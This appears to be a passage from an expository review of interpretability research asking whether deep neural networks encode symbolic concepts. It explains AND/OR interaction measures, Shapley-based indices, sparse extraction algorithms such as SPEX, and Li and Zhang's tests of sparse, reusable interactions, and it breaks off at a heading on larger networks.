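# Do Deep Neural Networks Encode Symbolic Concepts? Sparse Interactions and the Representation Bottleneck Hypothesis

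## The question and the main answers to it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many layers of simple units. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, and each connection between units has a strength, its weight. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. An image goes in as pixel values, and a sentence as a list of numbers for each word. The output may be a probability for each possible label, such as "positive review" or "motorbike". Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. The finished weights play the role of the program in a conventional computer, a comparison made in *On the proper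 treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988).

Researchers call a trained neural network a black box because its weights and activations, though all open to inspection, explain so little. The hidden units, which lie between input and output, have no assigned meaning, since training corrects the output and lets these units take whatever values help. Modern networks can also have billions or trillions of weights, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* According to McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, the mechanisms behind the networks' behaviour remain poorly understood.

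The complete explanation of why a network gave a sentence a certain label is a very long calculation. The question is whether a much shorter explanation is also true, namely that the network has learned a modest number of concepts and its output follows from which of them are present and how they combine. Some researchers think so, though they disagree about where to look for the concepts. Others think there is nothing, or almost nothing, beyond the calculation. This dispute has led to another, about which concepts networks learn easily in training and which they tend to miss.

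### Symbols and connectionism

The question predates deep neural networks. In this debate, a symbol is a discrete unit that can recur and combine with other units into larger wholes. Words are the usual example. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but mean different things because the order differs. Digits in a sum and letters in a logical formula work the same way. Classical cognitive science modelled thinking as operations on symbols, while connectionists proposed networks of units and weights instead.

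In the best-known attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn required two things of a symbolic system. Its complex representations must contain simpler ones as real parts, and its operations must respond to that structure. For example, a machine might write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" physically contains "A", and one rule covers every case. In a network, a node labelled "A and B" may excite a node labelled "A", but the first node has no "A" inside it, and the link between them does not help the network get from "C and D" to "C".

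Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument concerned systematicity, the fact that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, native English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". This is expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts. It would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate node, because a network could then have one node without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. They did not object to the idea of a network that implements a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do.

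Smolensky, writing in the same year, held instead that a concept in a network is a pattern of activity over many units, and that every unit takes part in many such patterns. One early network for turning English verbs into the past tense represented "go" as activity across a large number of sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", rather than with a single unit. On this view, concepts and rules can still describe what such a network does, but only incompletely or approximately, and an exact description has to refer to its units and weights.

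McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues name the current positions. Eliminativists expect theories of networks to replace talk of symbols. Implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues defend limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems closely but not exactly.

The behaviour to be explained has changed since 1988. Griffiths and colleagues argue that large language models now combine familiar elements in new ways about as well as people do on the same tests, and abilities of this kind were the classic evidence for symbols in the mind. They still find symbols useful for describing the problems that a mind or a network has to solve. But if a system of weights and activations can show these abilities, researchers can no longer infer from them what is inside the system and have to examine it directly.

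### Two meanings of "encode"

Much of the disagreement depends on what "encodes" means. A researcher who writes that a network encodes a concept may be describing the network's behaviour or its mechanism.

On the behavioural reading, one can rewrite the network's outputs as the combined effect of a few discrete units. This only requires feeding in inputs and recording the outputs, not examining the network's internals. Li and Zhang (2023) start from this reading in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, where they describe a network's inference on a sample as something that can be "rewritten as the detection of specific concepts". They also worry that a rewriting that always adds up to the right total might be only a mathematical transformation, just as writing a person's age as a sum of powers of two doesn't show that ageing works in powers of two.

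On the mechanistic reading, the units exist inside the network and cause its behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn required this of any symbol system. They pointed out that the labels researchers write beside the nodes in a diagram do not qualify, because swapping them does not change how the network runs. A symbolic machine does behave differently when the symbols on its tape are swapped. Good evidence for the mechanistic reading therefore tends to involve an intervention, in which a researcher changes the supposed concept inside the network and checks whether the output changes to match.

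One reading can be true of a network without the other. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from conventional training. Their hidden units build the picture in very different ways. A description based only on the picture fits both networks equally well, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of mechanism produced the picture.

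A mechanism can also be simple and discrete even when reproducing its behaviour takes a very long list of input combinations. One example is a symbolic program that counts how many of ten switches are on and reports 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Its output can be written as a sum of effects, where each effect belongs to one combination of switches and appears only when all the switches in that combination are on. There are 1,023 such combinations, and the sum needs a separate effect for every one.

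### Masking a sentence

To test the behavioural reading, researchers need to measure what the parts of an input contribute, separately and together. Li and Zhang use the sentence "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Each word is an input variable, a piece of the input that the analysis treats as one unit. The sentence has n = 5 input variables, and N is the set of all five.

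The analyst chooses what counts as a variable. Li and Zhang divide a 3D object of 2,500 points into eight to ten parts, such as the seat, light and front wheel of a motorbike. For photographs, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses square patches of the image, because a calculation over every pixel would require too much computation.

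To find out how the words affect the network's output, an experimenter masks some of them and runs the network again. The network still needs a number as input for each masked variable, so the experimenter substitutes a baseline value, which stands for "this variable is absent", and leaves the unmasked variables unchanged. A five-word sentence has 2⁵ = 32 versions, including the intact one and the one with every word masked. Ten variables give 1,024 versions, and each further variable doubles the number.

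The right baseline depends on the data. For photographs and tabular data, both papers use the variable's average value over the dataset. Li and Zhang use zero for the pixels of handwritten digits and the centre of the whole object for 3D points. Words have no obvious average, so experimenters have to choose a neutral substitute. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of baseline matters.

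The network's response to each version also has to be a single number, the output score. The notation v(S) means the score when only the variables in the set S are unmasked. So v(N) is the score for the whole sentence, v({green, hand}) is the score when those two words are left and the other three are masked, and v(∅) is the score when every word is masked. For classification the usual choice is the log odds of the correct answer. If p is the probability that the network gives to that answer, the score is

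log( p / (1 − p) ).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. An increase of only 0.09 in probability, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore produces a large change in the score.

Suppose the network's task is to tell whether the sentence describes a beginner. Masking "green" leaves a remark about a hand, and masking "hand" leaves one about somebody green, neither of which has much to do with beginners. If the network has learned the phrase, part of the score should appear only when both words are present. Li and Zhang call a set like {green, hand} an interaction concept and describe the relationship between its members as an AND. A formula from game theory separates this joint effect from what each word contributes alone.

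### Who holds what

The behavioural answer comes mainly from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They hold that a well-trained network's score on any input comes almost entirely from a few interactions like {green, hand}, and that many of the same interactions recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task. They count interactions that pass tests of these claims as symbolic concepts.

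McCoy and colleagues argue that a network's internal vectors, the lists of activations that represent a sentence or a sum, have an approximately symbolic structure in which each element is bound to its position. The network would therefore represent "cats" differently as the subject of a sentence than as the object, though both involve the same element. They use a scheme called the tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed decades earlier.

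A third answer, opposed to both, is that networks need no discrete concepts at all. Its oldest supporters are the eliminativists, chiefly David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose models were among those Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked. Some newer work on trained networks suggests the same. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the procedure children learn at school. Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training splits what should be one concept into redundant pieces and tangles them with unrelated ones. Their view gives eliminativists only limited support, though, because they treat the tangle as a defect that better training might fix and think networks would generalise better without it.

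There are two answers to the question about learning. Deng and colleagues (2021) argue that the joint effect of two variables is typically strong when nearly all the other variables are masked or nearly all are present, and weak when about half are present. They named this weakness in the middle range the representation bottleneck and took it to mean that networks and people rely on different kinds of visual pattern. Deng, Ren and colleagues still defend the hypothesis in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), where they rename it and extend it to language models and 3D data.

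The rival view, which comes from the same circle of researchers, is that combinations of variables get steadily harder to learn as they get larger, with no special difficulty at middle sizes, so two variables are easier than five and five are easier than twenty. In their survey of related work, Li and Zhang discuss the bottleneck alongside a proof by Ren and colleagues that Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, are less likely to encode high-order interactions.

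"Order" has two meanings in this research. In the bottleneck papers it means context size, the number of other variables present while the experimenter measures one pair. In work on AND interactions it means set size, the number of variables in the combination itself. The pair {green, hand} always has a set size of two, but its context size can be anything from zero to three, depending on how many other words are present. Two graphs of interaction strength against "order" can therefore have quite different shapes and both be correct.

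## How interactions between inputs are measured

### The AND interaction

To measure the AND interaction between "green" and "hand", leave the other three words of the sentence masked for now. Suppose the network then returns these scores:

| Unmasked words | Output score |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| green | 0.2 |
| hand | 0.1 |
| green, hand | 1.5 |

By itself, "green" adds 0.2 to the score and "hand" adds 0.1. If the two words worked independently, unmasking both would give 0.3. The actual score is 1.5, and the extra 1.2 is the effect of the AND interaction {green, hand}.

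Larger sets need more subtraction. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, use the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". To isolate what these words do only as a trio, one has to remove the effects of the three single words and of the three pairs. The general formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

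Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and the subsets include the empty set and S itself. The score for T gets a plus sign if T lacks an even number of the variables in S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For {green, hand} this gives 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. For a trio, the formula gives the score with all three words, minus the three scores with two words, plus the three scores with one word, minus the score with none. The signs alternate to prevent double counting. Each word belongs to two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pair scores removes its individual effect twice, and adding the one-word scores restores it once.

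An effect can also be negative. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed the effects for a language model that rates film reviews, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect, but the pair had a strong positive one. All the effects summed to a score of +0.98. Masking "never" removed every effect involving that word, and the score dropped to −0.96.

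The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to calculate how much a group of players gains by cooperating, beyond what its smaller subgroups could. Ren and colleagues treat the input variables as the players and the output score as the winnings. Game theorists call the result a Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call the calculation a Möbius transform.

### Why the effects always add up

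Adding up the effects of all the sets inside T gives the network's score when only T is unmasked:

v(T) = Σ I(S), summed over all subsets S of T.

This property is called universal matching. In the example, the score for "green" alone is 0.2 and the score for both words is 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.5. The equation holds for all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a full proof in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. The idea is to replace each I(S) in the sum with its formula and count how often each score v(L) appears. The score v(T) appears once, with a plus sign. For each smaller set L within T, v(L) appears once for every set that contains L and lies within T. Half of those sets add an even number of variables to L and half add an odd number, so the plus and minus signs cancel and only v(T) is left.

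Ren and colleagues also show that no other list of AND effects has this property. There are 2ⁿ scores and 2ⁿ effects, and one can solve for the effects in order of set size, starting with the empty set and then the single variables.

This argument does not depend on neural networks and works equally well for a table of random numbers. Qin and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem as a reason to consider interactions the "detailed inference patterns that constitute the LLM's internal logic". Evidence that networks encode concepts has to come from results that could have turned out otherwise, such as how few effects are large and whether the same ones recur.

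### OR interactions

AND effects are a clumsy way to describe some simple behaviour. In a short note called *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) give the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to show that the review is negative. Suppose the score for "negative" is 1 when at least one of them is unmasked and 0 when both are masked. The AND effects are then 1 for "boring", 1 for "disappointing" and −1 for the pair. The −1 only corrects for counting the same evidence twice, and doesn't mean that the two words together make the review less negative.

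An OR interaction has an effect as soon as any variable in its set is unmasked. For a non-empty set S, its formula is

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T means that everything except T is unmasked. For the two adjectives this gives −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1. The OR effect of each adjective alone is 1 − 1 = 0, since masking one of them changes nothing while the other is there. So a single OR effect does the work of three AND effects, and the saving grows quickly. Five interchangeable words need 31 AND effects, alternating between 1 and −1, but still only one OR effect.

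Conversely, describing the phrase "green hand" with OR interactions takes three effects (1.4, 1.3 and −1.2), which make it hard to see that each word has little effect on its own.

Qin and colleagues show that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped and the sign reversed. OR effects therefore have their own version of universal matching, in which the score for any masked input is v(∅) plus the effects of every set with at least one unmasked member.

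### Splitting the output between AND and OR

Most sentences contain both fixed phrases and near-synonyms, so Li and Zhang treat the output as a mixture. They divide each score into two parts,

v_AND(T) = ½·v(T) + p(T) and v_OR(T) = ½·v(T) − p(T),

and compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. The number p(T) can be anything, because the two parts always add up to the true score. A computer starts with every p(T) at zero and adjusts them to make the sum of the absolute values of all the effects as small as possible. Statisticians use the same penalty, under the name LASSO, to find short explanations of data. It discourages large effects that cancel each other out, and it tends to push most effects to zero.

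In the film review, the starting point gives half of the score to the AND part and half to the OR part. The AND effects are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the OR effect of the pair is 0.5, so their absolute values add up to 2. Moving the whole score to the OR part reduces this total to 1. It can't go lower because the effects must add up to the score with both words unmasked, which is 1.

Li and Zhang shorten the list further by tolerating small errors. The procedure may change each masked score by up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅) if that helps to remove effects. For example, if v(∅) is 0 and v(N) is 1.5, each score may change by up to 0.075. The remaining effects then match the original scores only approximately, which Li and Zhang describe as a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness.

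A second drawback is that the explanation is no longer unique. With n variables there are 2ⁿ scores but twice as many effects, 2ⁿ of each type, so infinitely many lists of effects reproduce the scores exactly. The procedure chooses among these lists by their total size, so an AND-OR explanation depends partly on the analyst's preference for short lists. But that preference can't make every function look simple, because a table of random scores would still need about as many effects as it has entries.

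The last step is to decide which effects count as salient. Qin and colleagues, for example, rescale the absolute effects to run from 0 to 1 and keep those above 0.1.

### The interaction of a pair in context

The AND effect of {green, hand} describes how the two words work together when every other word is masked. In a real sentence the other words are there, and they may strengthen the joint effect or weaken it. The bottleneck papers therefore use a different measure. For two variables i and j, and a context S made up of other variables, they define

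Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Δv is how much more i adds to the score when j is present than when j is absent, with the variables in the context S unmasked throughout. If S is empty, Δv equals the AND effect of the pair. The pair interaction at context size m, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), is the average of Δv over all contexts of exactly m variables.

Suppose that "he" and "is" make no difference to how "green" and "hand" work together, but that "a" does, since people usually say "a green hand". Let the joint effect be 1.2 when "a" is masked and 1.8 when it is unmasked. The averages are then as follows:

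| Context size m | Contexts | Pair interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 1.2 |
| 1 | {he}, {is}, {a} | 1.4 |
| 2 | {he, is}, {he, a}, {is, a} | 1.6 |
| 3 | {he, is, a} | 1.8 |

To describe a whole network, Deng and colleagues average the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) over many pairs and many inputs. They divide the result by its mean over all context sizes to get the normalised strength J⁽ᵐ⁾, which equals 1 at a context size of average strength. Because of this division, J⁽ᵐ⁾ shows how the strength of a network's interactions is spread over context sizes but does not measure their overall strength.

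J⁽ᵐ⁾ also averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel. If a pair has a joint effect of +1 in half of the contexts of some size and −1 in the other half, the average is zero and J⁽ᵐ⁾ registers no interaction at that size.

Deng and colleagues show that pair interactions, like AND effects, can be used to break down the whole score, with v(N) equal to v(∅), plus what each variable adds on its own, plus a weighted sum of all the pair interactions. The weight for context size m is (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)), with each pair counted in both directions, so it falls steadily as m grows. With five words, the weights for m = 0 to 3 are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With 100 variables, an interaction in the largest context has only 1/99 of the weight of one in an empty context. J⁽ᵐ⁾ leaves these weights out, so a high value at large m doesn't mean that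 those interactions make up much of the score.

"Order" means set size for an AND interaction and context size for a pair interaction. In the "green hand" example, "a", "green" and "hand" also form an AND interaction of set size three. Its effect is 0.6, the amount that "a" adds to the joint effect of the other two. This interaction raises the pair interaction at context sizes one, two and three. An order-three AND interaction is therefore a single effect, while an order-three pair interaction is an average that can include AND effects of several set sizes. An exact formula relates the two kinds of interaction.

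### Relation to the Shapley value

Many users of machine learning meet these ideas through the Shapley value, which assigns one number to each variable. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in a 1953 paper on dividing winnings fairly among players. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that variable is unmasked, taken over every possible order of unmasking the variables one at a time. It also equals the sum of the variable's shares when each AND effect is divided equally among its members.

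*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that recognises study rooms. A book adds 3 to the score, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2. The Shapley value is 3 + 2/3 for the book and 2/3 each for the desk and the lamp, which adds up to the total score of 5. A simpler method, occlusion, masks one object and records how far the score falls. It gives the book 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each. These values add up to 9 because occlusion counts the joint effect of 2 in full for each of the three objects.

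Dividing up the effects loses information. In the five-word sentence, "green" gets its own 0.2, half of the pair's 1.2 and a third of the trio's 0.6, for a total of 1.0. "Hand" gets 0.9 and "a" gets 0.2. A network with no interactions, in which the three words added 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, would have the same Shapley values.

Game theorists have since extended the Shapley value from single variables to sets. The Shapley interaction index of a pair is the average of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) over all context sizes. For "green" and "hand" this is the average of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, which is 1.5. The index can also be computed from AND effects, using a rule from Li and Zhang's note that treats the pair as a single player and gives it an equal share of every interaction that contains it. The pair gets all of its own effect of 1.2 and half of the trio's 0.6, because the trio now has two players. The total is again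 1.5.

For the Shapley-Taylor index, the analyst chooses a maximum set size k, also called the order. Sets with fewer than k inputs keep their AND effects, and the index divides the effects of larger sets among their subsets of size k. If k is 2, the trio's 0.6 is divided among its three pairs, and the pair "green" and "hand" ends up with 1.4. The scores of all the sets add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is not true of the Shapley interaction index.

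So there are at least four defensible answers to the question of how strongly "green" and "hand" interact in this sentence:

| Measure | Share of the trio's 0.6 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND interaction | none | 1.2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, k = 2 | one third | 1.4 |
| Shapley interaction index | one half | 1.5 |
| Pair interaction, m = 3 | all | 1.8 |

The measures differ only in how they treat larger sets. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use a general form of this result in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. For a broad family of indices, the score of a set is a weighted sum of the AND effects of all the sets that contain it, and the weights depend only on the numbers of variables involved. The family includes the Banzhaf value, which, like the Shapley value, gives each member of a pair half of the joint effect, but gives each member of a trio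 a quarter instead of a third. Anyone who has the AND effects can therefore compute the other measures without running the network again.

### The cost of exact measurement

Measuring the AND interaction between two variables takes four runs of the network, and measuring one among five takes 32, however long the text is. But researchers don't know in advance which sets of variables matter, and measuring every set takes 2ⁿ runs for n variables, or about a million for 20. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues point out that a prompt of 8,000 words would take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ runs, and that nobody could interpret that many effects anyway.

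Deng and colleagues estimated J⁽ᵐ⁾ by averaging over a sample of pairs, contexts and images, because a photograph has far too many contexts to run them all, even with patches instead of pixels as the variables. Sampling works less well for finding individual interactions, because a random sample of sets will probably miss the few whose interactions are large. Checking only small sets still leaves too many to run, since 100 variables have more than 75 million subsets of size five.

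Faster methods therefore assume that most effects are zero or close to it, and use masks designed to find the rest. The basic idea is the same as in group testing, which dates from the screening of soldiers for syphilis. Laboratories pooled blood from many men and tested individuals only if the pool was positive. Masking a block of variables removes every AND interaction that involves any of them. The change in the score is the sum of those effects, and if the score doesn't change, the search can move on to another block.

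In 2024, Kang and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called the Sparse Möbius Transform. If there are K non-zero effects, each involving at most t variables, the number of runs grows roughly as K·t·log n instead of 2ⁿ. The proof assumes that the non-zero effects are scattered at random among the possible sets. This assumption probably fails for language, because words that form phrases tend to be close together.

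Noise caused more trouble in practice because calculating an AND effect involves adding and subtracting many scores, and small errors in those scores accumulate. For a set of ten variables, the formula combines 1,024 scores. If their errors are independent, the error in the effect is about 32 times the error in a single score.

### SPEX and its successors

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the noise by replacing AND effects with Fourier coefficients. Like an AND effect, a Fourier coefficient belongs to a set of variables, but it contributes to the score no matter which variables are masked. It is added when an even number of the variables in its set are unmasked and subtracted when the number is odd. Each coefficient is an average over scores, so errors tend to cancel.

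SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that these involve few variables. In the experiments, Kang and colleagues designed the masks for sets of up to about five variables. The masks sort the coefficients into groups, and the scores give the total for each group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one large coefficient. To identify its set, SPEX repeats the runs with certain variables flipped between masked and unmasked. Each repeat either reverses the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on the set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX chooses the flips using an error-correcting code, so it can still identify the set if a few signs are misread. It then subtracts the coefficient from the other groups that include it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and repeats the process.

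This works for inputs of about 1,000 variables. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so going from 100 variables to 1,000 increases it by only half. But *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 100 variables already require about 20,000 runs, which is too many for a large language model.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its variables usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, and found that more than 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX runs the network on random masks, trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the network's scores, and extracts the coefficients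 from the trees. Decision trees suit hierarchical functions because they add one variable at a time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full list.

Fourier terms do not isolate AND interactions. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that a single AND of d variables has 2ᵈ non-zero Fourier coefficients, one for every subset, all equally large. A network that computed only one AND would therefore pass the hierarchy test perfectly, so the 80% figure may partly reflect how ANDs are represented in Fourier terms. Whether a function counts as sparse depends on which terms the analyst uses, and some functions are sparse only in Fourier terms. For example, the program that checks whether an odd number of ten switches are on needs 1,023 AND effects but only two Fourier coefficients, a constant and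 one for the full set.

Erginbas and colleagues return to AND effects and choose each mask based on earlier results. For s effects of at most d variables each, their algorithm needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) runs, which they prove is close to the minimum. It assumes that all other effects are exactly zero and that the non-zero ones never cancel. "Boring" and "disappointing" break the second assumption because masking "boring" leaves the score at 1, as the effects 1 and −1 cancel. The algorithm would therefore find no interactions involving the word. Erginbas and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated queries to networks of logic gates and metabolic reactions, where such cancellation is less of a problem because every connection counts positively.

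ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, keeps the decision trees but computes exact Shapley, Banzhaf and AND interactions directly from them. Extracting Fourier coefficients can take time that grows exponentially with tree depth, and the new calculation avoids that growth. In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it handled inputs with more than 1,000 variables.

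The trees only approximate the network, so Thies and colleagues also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. This helps mainly when there are fewer than 30 variables. For interactions among up to k of the n variables, the number of runs has to be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, or the correction adds more noise than it removes. With 1,000 variables, that means far more than 1,000 runs for pairs and far more than a million for groups of three.

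Researchers who use AND-OR interactions have started to rely on this work. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that exact extraction still requires a lot of computation and names the Sparse Möbius Transform, SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical alternatives. But these methods can't be the main evidence that networks are sparse, because trees are sparse by construction. A set of variables gets no interaction unless its members appear together on some path through a tree. The independent check is to test whether the short list of interactions predicts the network's scores on masks that the method has not seen. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 10,000 random masks per input, and it reconstructed the scores up to 20% better than methods that score each variable separately.

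Testing on random masks provides evidence, but it covers a narrow range of masks. A random mask hides each variable with probability one half, so for a 1,000-word input, nearly all the test masks leave between 450 and 550 words visible. A list of interactions can therefore do well on this test and still be wrong about the intact text.

Comparing interactions with human judgement is harder still. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that those annotations record which pieces of text people considered relevant, but not which pieces have to be combined.

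## The case that networks rely on a few reusable interactions

In 2021, Ren and colleagues found that between 10 and 100 AND interactions are usually enough to approximate a trained network's output, and they called these interactions concepts. The effects could still be only a mathematical transformation, so Li and Zhang asked what else should be true if the interactions are real concepts. They listed four properties that the formula for AND interactions does not guarantee. Only a few interactions should matter for any one input. The same ones should appear in other inputs of the same category, and in other networks trained for the same task. An interaction that counts as evidence for a category in one input should not count against it in another.

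### The four tests

Li and Zhang trained networks of several designs, from simple five-layer ones to image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG, on six tasks. The networks had to tell whether X had won a game of tic-tac-toe, work out a position inside a building from wifi signal strength, and recognise handwritten threes, faces with glasses, birds and 3D objects. Every network was at least 95% accurate.

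For the images and 3D objects, the variables were parts that people had marked by hand. Each face had nine: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. "Nose" was therefore the same variable in every face, which was necessary for telling whether an interaction recurred.

To test sparsity, Li and Zhang counted the salient interactions for each input, defined as those whose absolute effect was more than 5% of the largest effect for that input. They found only about 20 to 80 per input. Nine parts have 512 possible combinations, so this is about 4% to 16% of them. The result doesn't seem to depend on marking the parts by hand. When an algorithm divided photographs of faces into patches of similar pixels instead, the effects were still sparse, and the salient combinations included one that made up half a face and one that contained both eyes.

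To test whether interactions recur across inputs, Li and Zhang counted how often each combination was salient among the inputs of one category, such as motorbikes, and put the most frequent ones in what they call a concept dictionary. They then measured the average share of an input's salient interactions that the dictionary contained. This share would be low, even for a long dictionary, if every motorbike had its own interactions. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80%. For objects with nine parts, a random dictionary of that size would cover only 6% to 20%.

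These figures are for interactions above 10% of the largest effect. With the 5% threshold, the dictionaries needed 40 to 150 entries to do as well. The categories were also narrow, so the same interactions were more likely to recur. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang used only games that X had won with the middle row. They do not mention testing a dictionary on held-out inputs.

The third test compared pairs of networks. Some pairs had the same design but started training from different random weights, and others had different designs. Li and Zhang gave both networks the same input and measured what share of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other. The results ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95, and were higher for interactions with larger effects. For two pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten threes, they were as follows:

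| Threshold for the first network | Two VGG-13 networks | Two VGG-16 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the largest effect | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Only the first network's threshold changes in this table, while the second network's list always includes every interaction above 5%. The bottom row shows that the strongest interactions in one network almost always appear somewhere in the other's longer list. When all salient interactions are counted, as in the top row, about two in five are missing from the other network's list. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, raised the top row's values slightly, to 0.66 and 0.62.

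For comparison, Li and Zhang drew random sets of interactions of the same sizes, which usually overlapped by less than 0.05. This baseline is easy to beat, since some overlap is expected if small combinations tend to be salient in every network.

The last test checked whether each interaction affected the score in a consistent direction. Li and Zhang counted the inputs of a category in which the interaction had a salient positive effect and those in which it had a salient negative one, then divided the larger count by their sum. An interaction that always pushes the score the same way gets 1, and one that raises it as often as it lowers it gets 0.5. The average was usually above 0.8. In the motorbikes, for example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples that Li and Zhang show, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame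 usually lowered it.

Rare interactions can score high here by chance. An interaction that is salient in only one input automatically scores 1, and one that is salient in two inputs scores 0.75 on average if its signs are random. Li and Zhang reduced this problem by weighting each interaction in proportion to how often it was salient.

When interactions are extracted from sentences, a reader can judge whether they make sense. One network had correctly labelled "It is not too fast and not too slow" as positive. The word "too" alone had an effect of −3.33, but the two instances of "not too" had effects of +6.49 and +4.87, which is roughly how a person would explain the sentence. In another example, a small language model, OPT-1.3B, was given "Diabetes is a chronic condition that affects how the body uses and stores", with "glucoses" as the target. "Diabetes" contributed 3.10 and the pair "body"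 and "stores" contributed 3.08, both of which make sense. The trio "affects", "and" and "stores" is harder to interpret. It contributed another 2.62, but few people would call it a concept. "Diabetes", "body" and "stores" together had an effect of −2.01, perhaps because "Diabetes" and the pair provide overlapping evidence that the sum would otherwise count twice.

### When networks fail the tests

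Li and Zhang also looked for conditions under which a network would fail to learn reusable interactions. They expected this when the training data contained no common patterns, or when the network did not need them.

In one experiment, Li and Zhang gave random labels to some of the training examples in the wifi task. A network can only get such examples right by memorising each one. As the share of random labels rose, the dictionaries covered fewer of the network's interactions, and the interactions became less consistent in direction. The same happened when they instead added random noise to the signals. They suggest that a task that is too hard would have a similar effect, because a network cannot distinguish difficult data from noise.

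These failures show that recurrence and consistent direction depend on what a network has learned. The formula alone does not produce them, since the effects in the noisy networks still added up exactly to the output, as they must. The experiments did not track whether noise also made the interactions less sparse.

In the third failure, the networks learned a shortcut. Li and Zhang coloured the birds in the photographs blue and the background red, then trained three image classifiers on the result. The classifiers reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 96% on the originals, but interactions among several patches now made up only a small part of the total effect. Any blue patch was enough to classify the image, so combining a head with a wing added little. Li and Zhang describe the networks as having collapsed into something close to a linear model, which just adds up the evidence from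 each patch.

This case also shows why sparsity alone is weak evidence. A purely linear model of nine patches would need only nine effects, fewer than any network that Li and Zhang say encodes concepts.

### Larger networks

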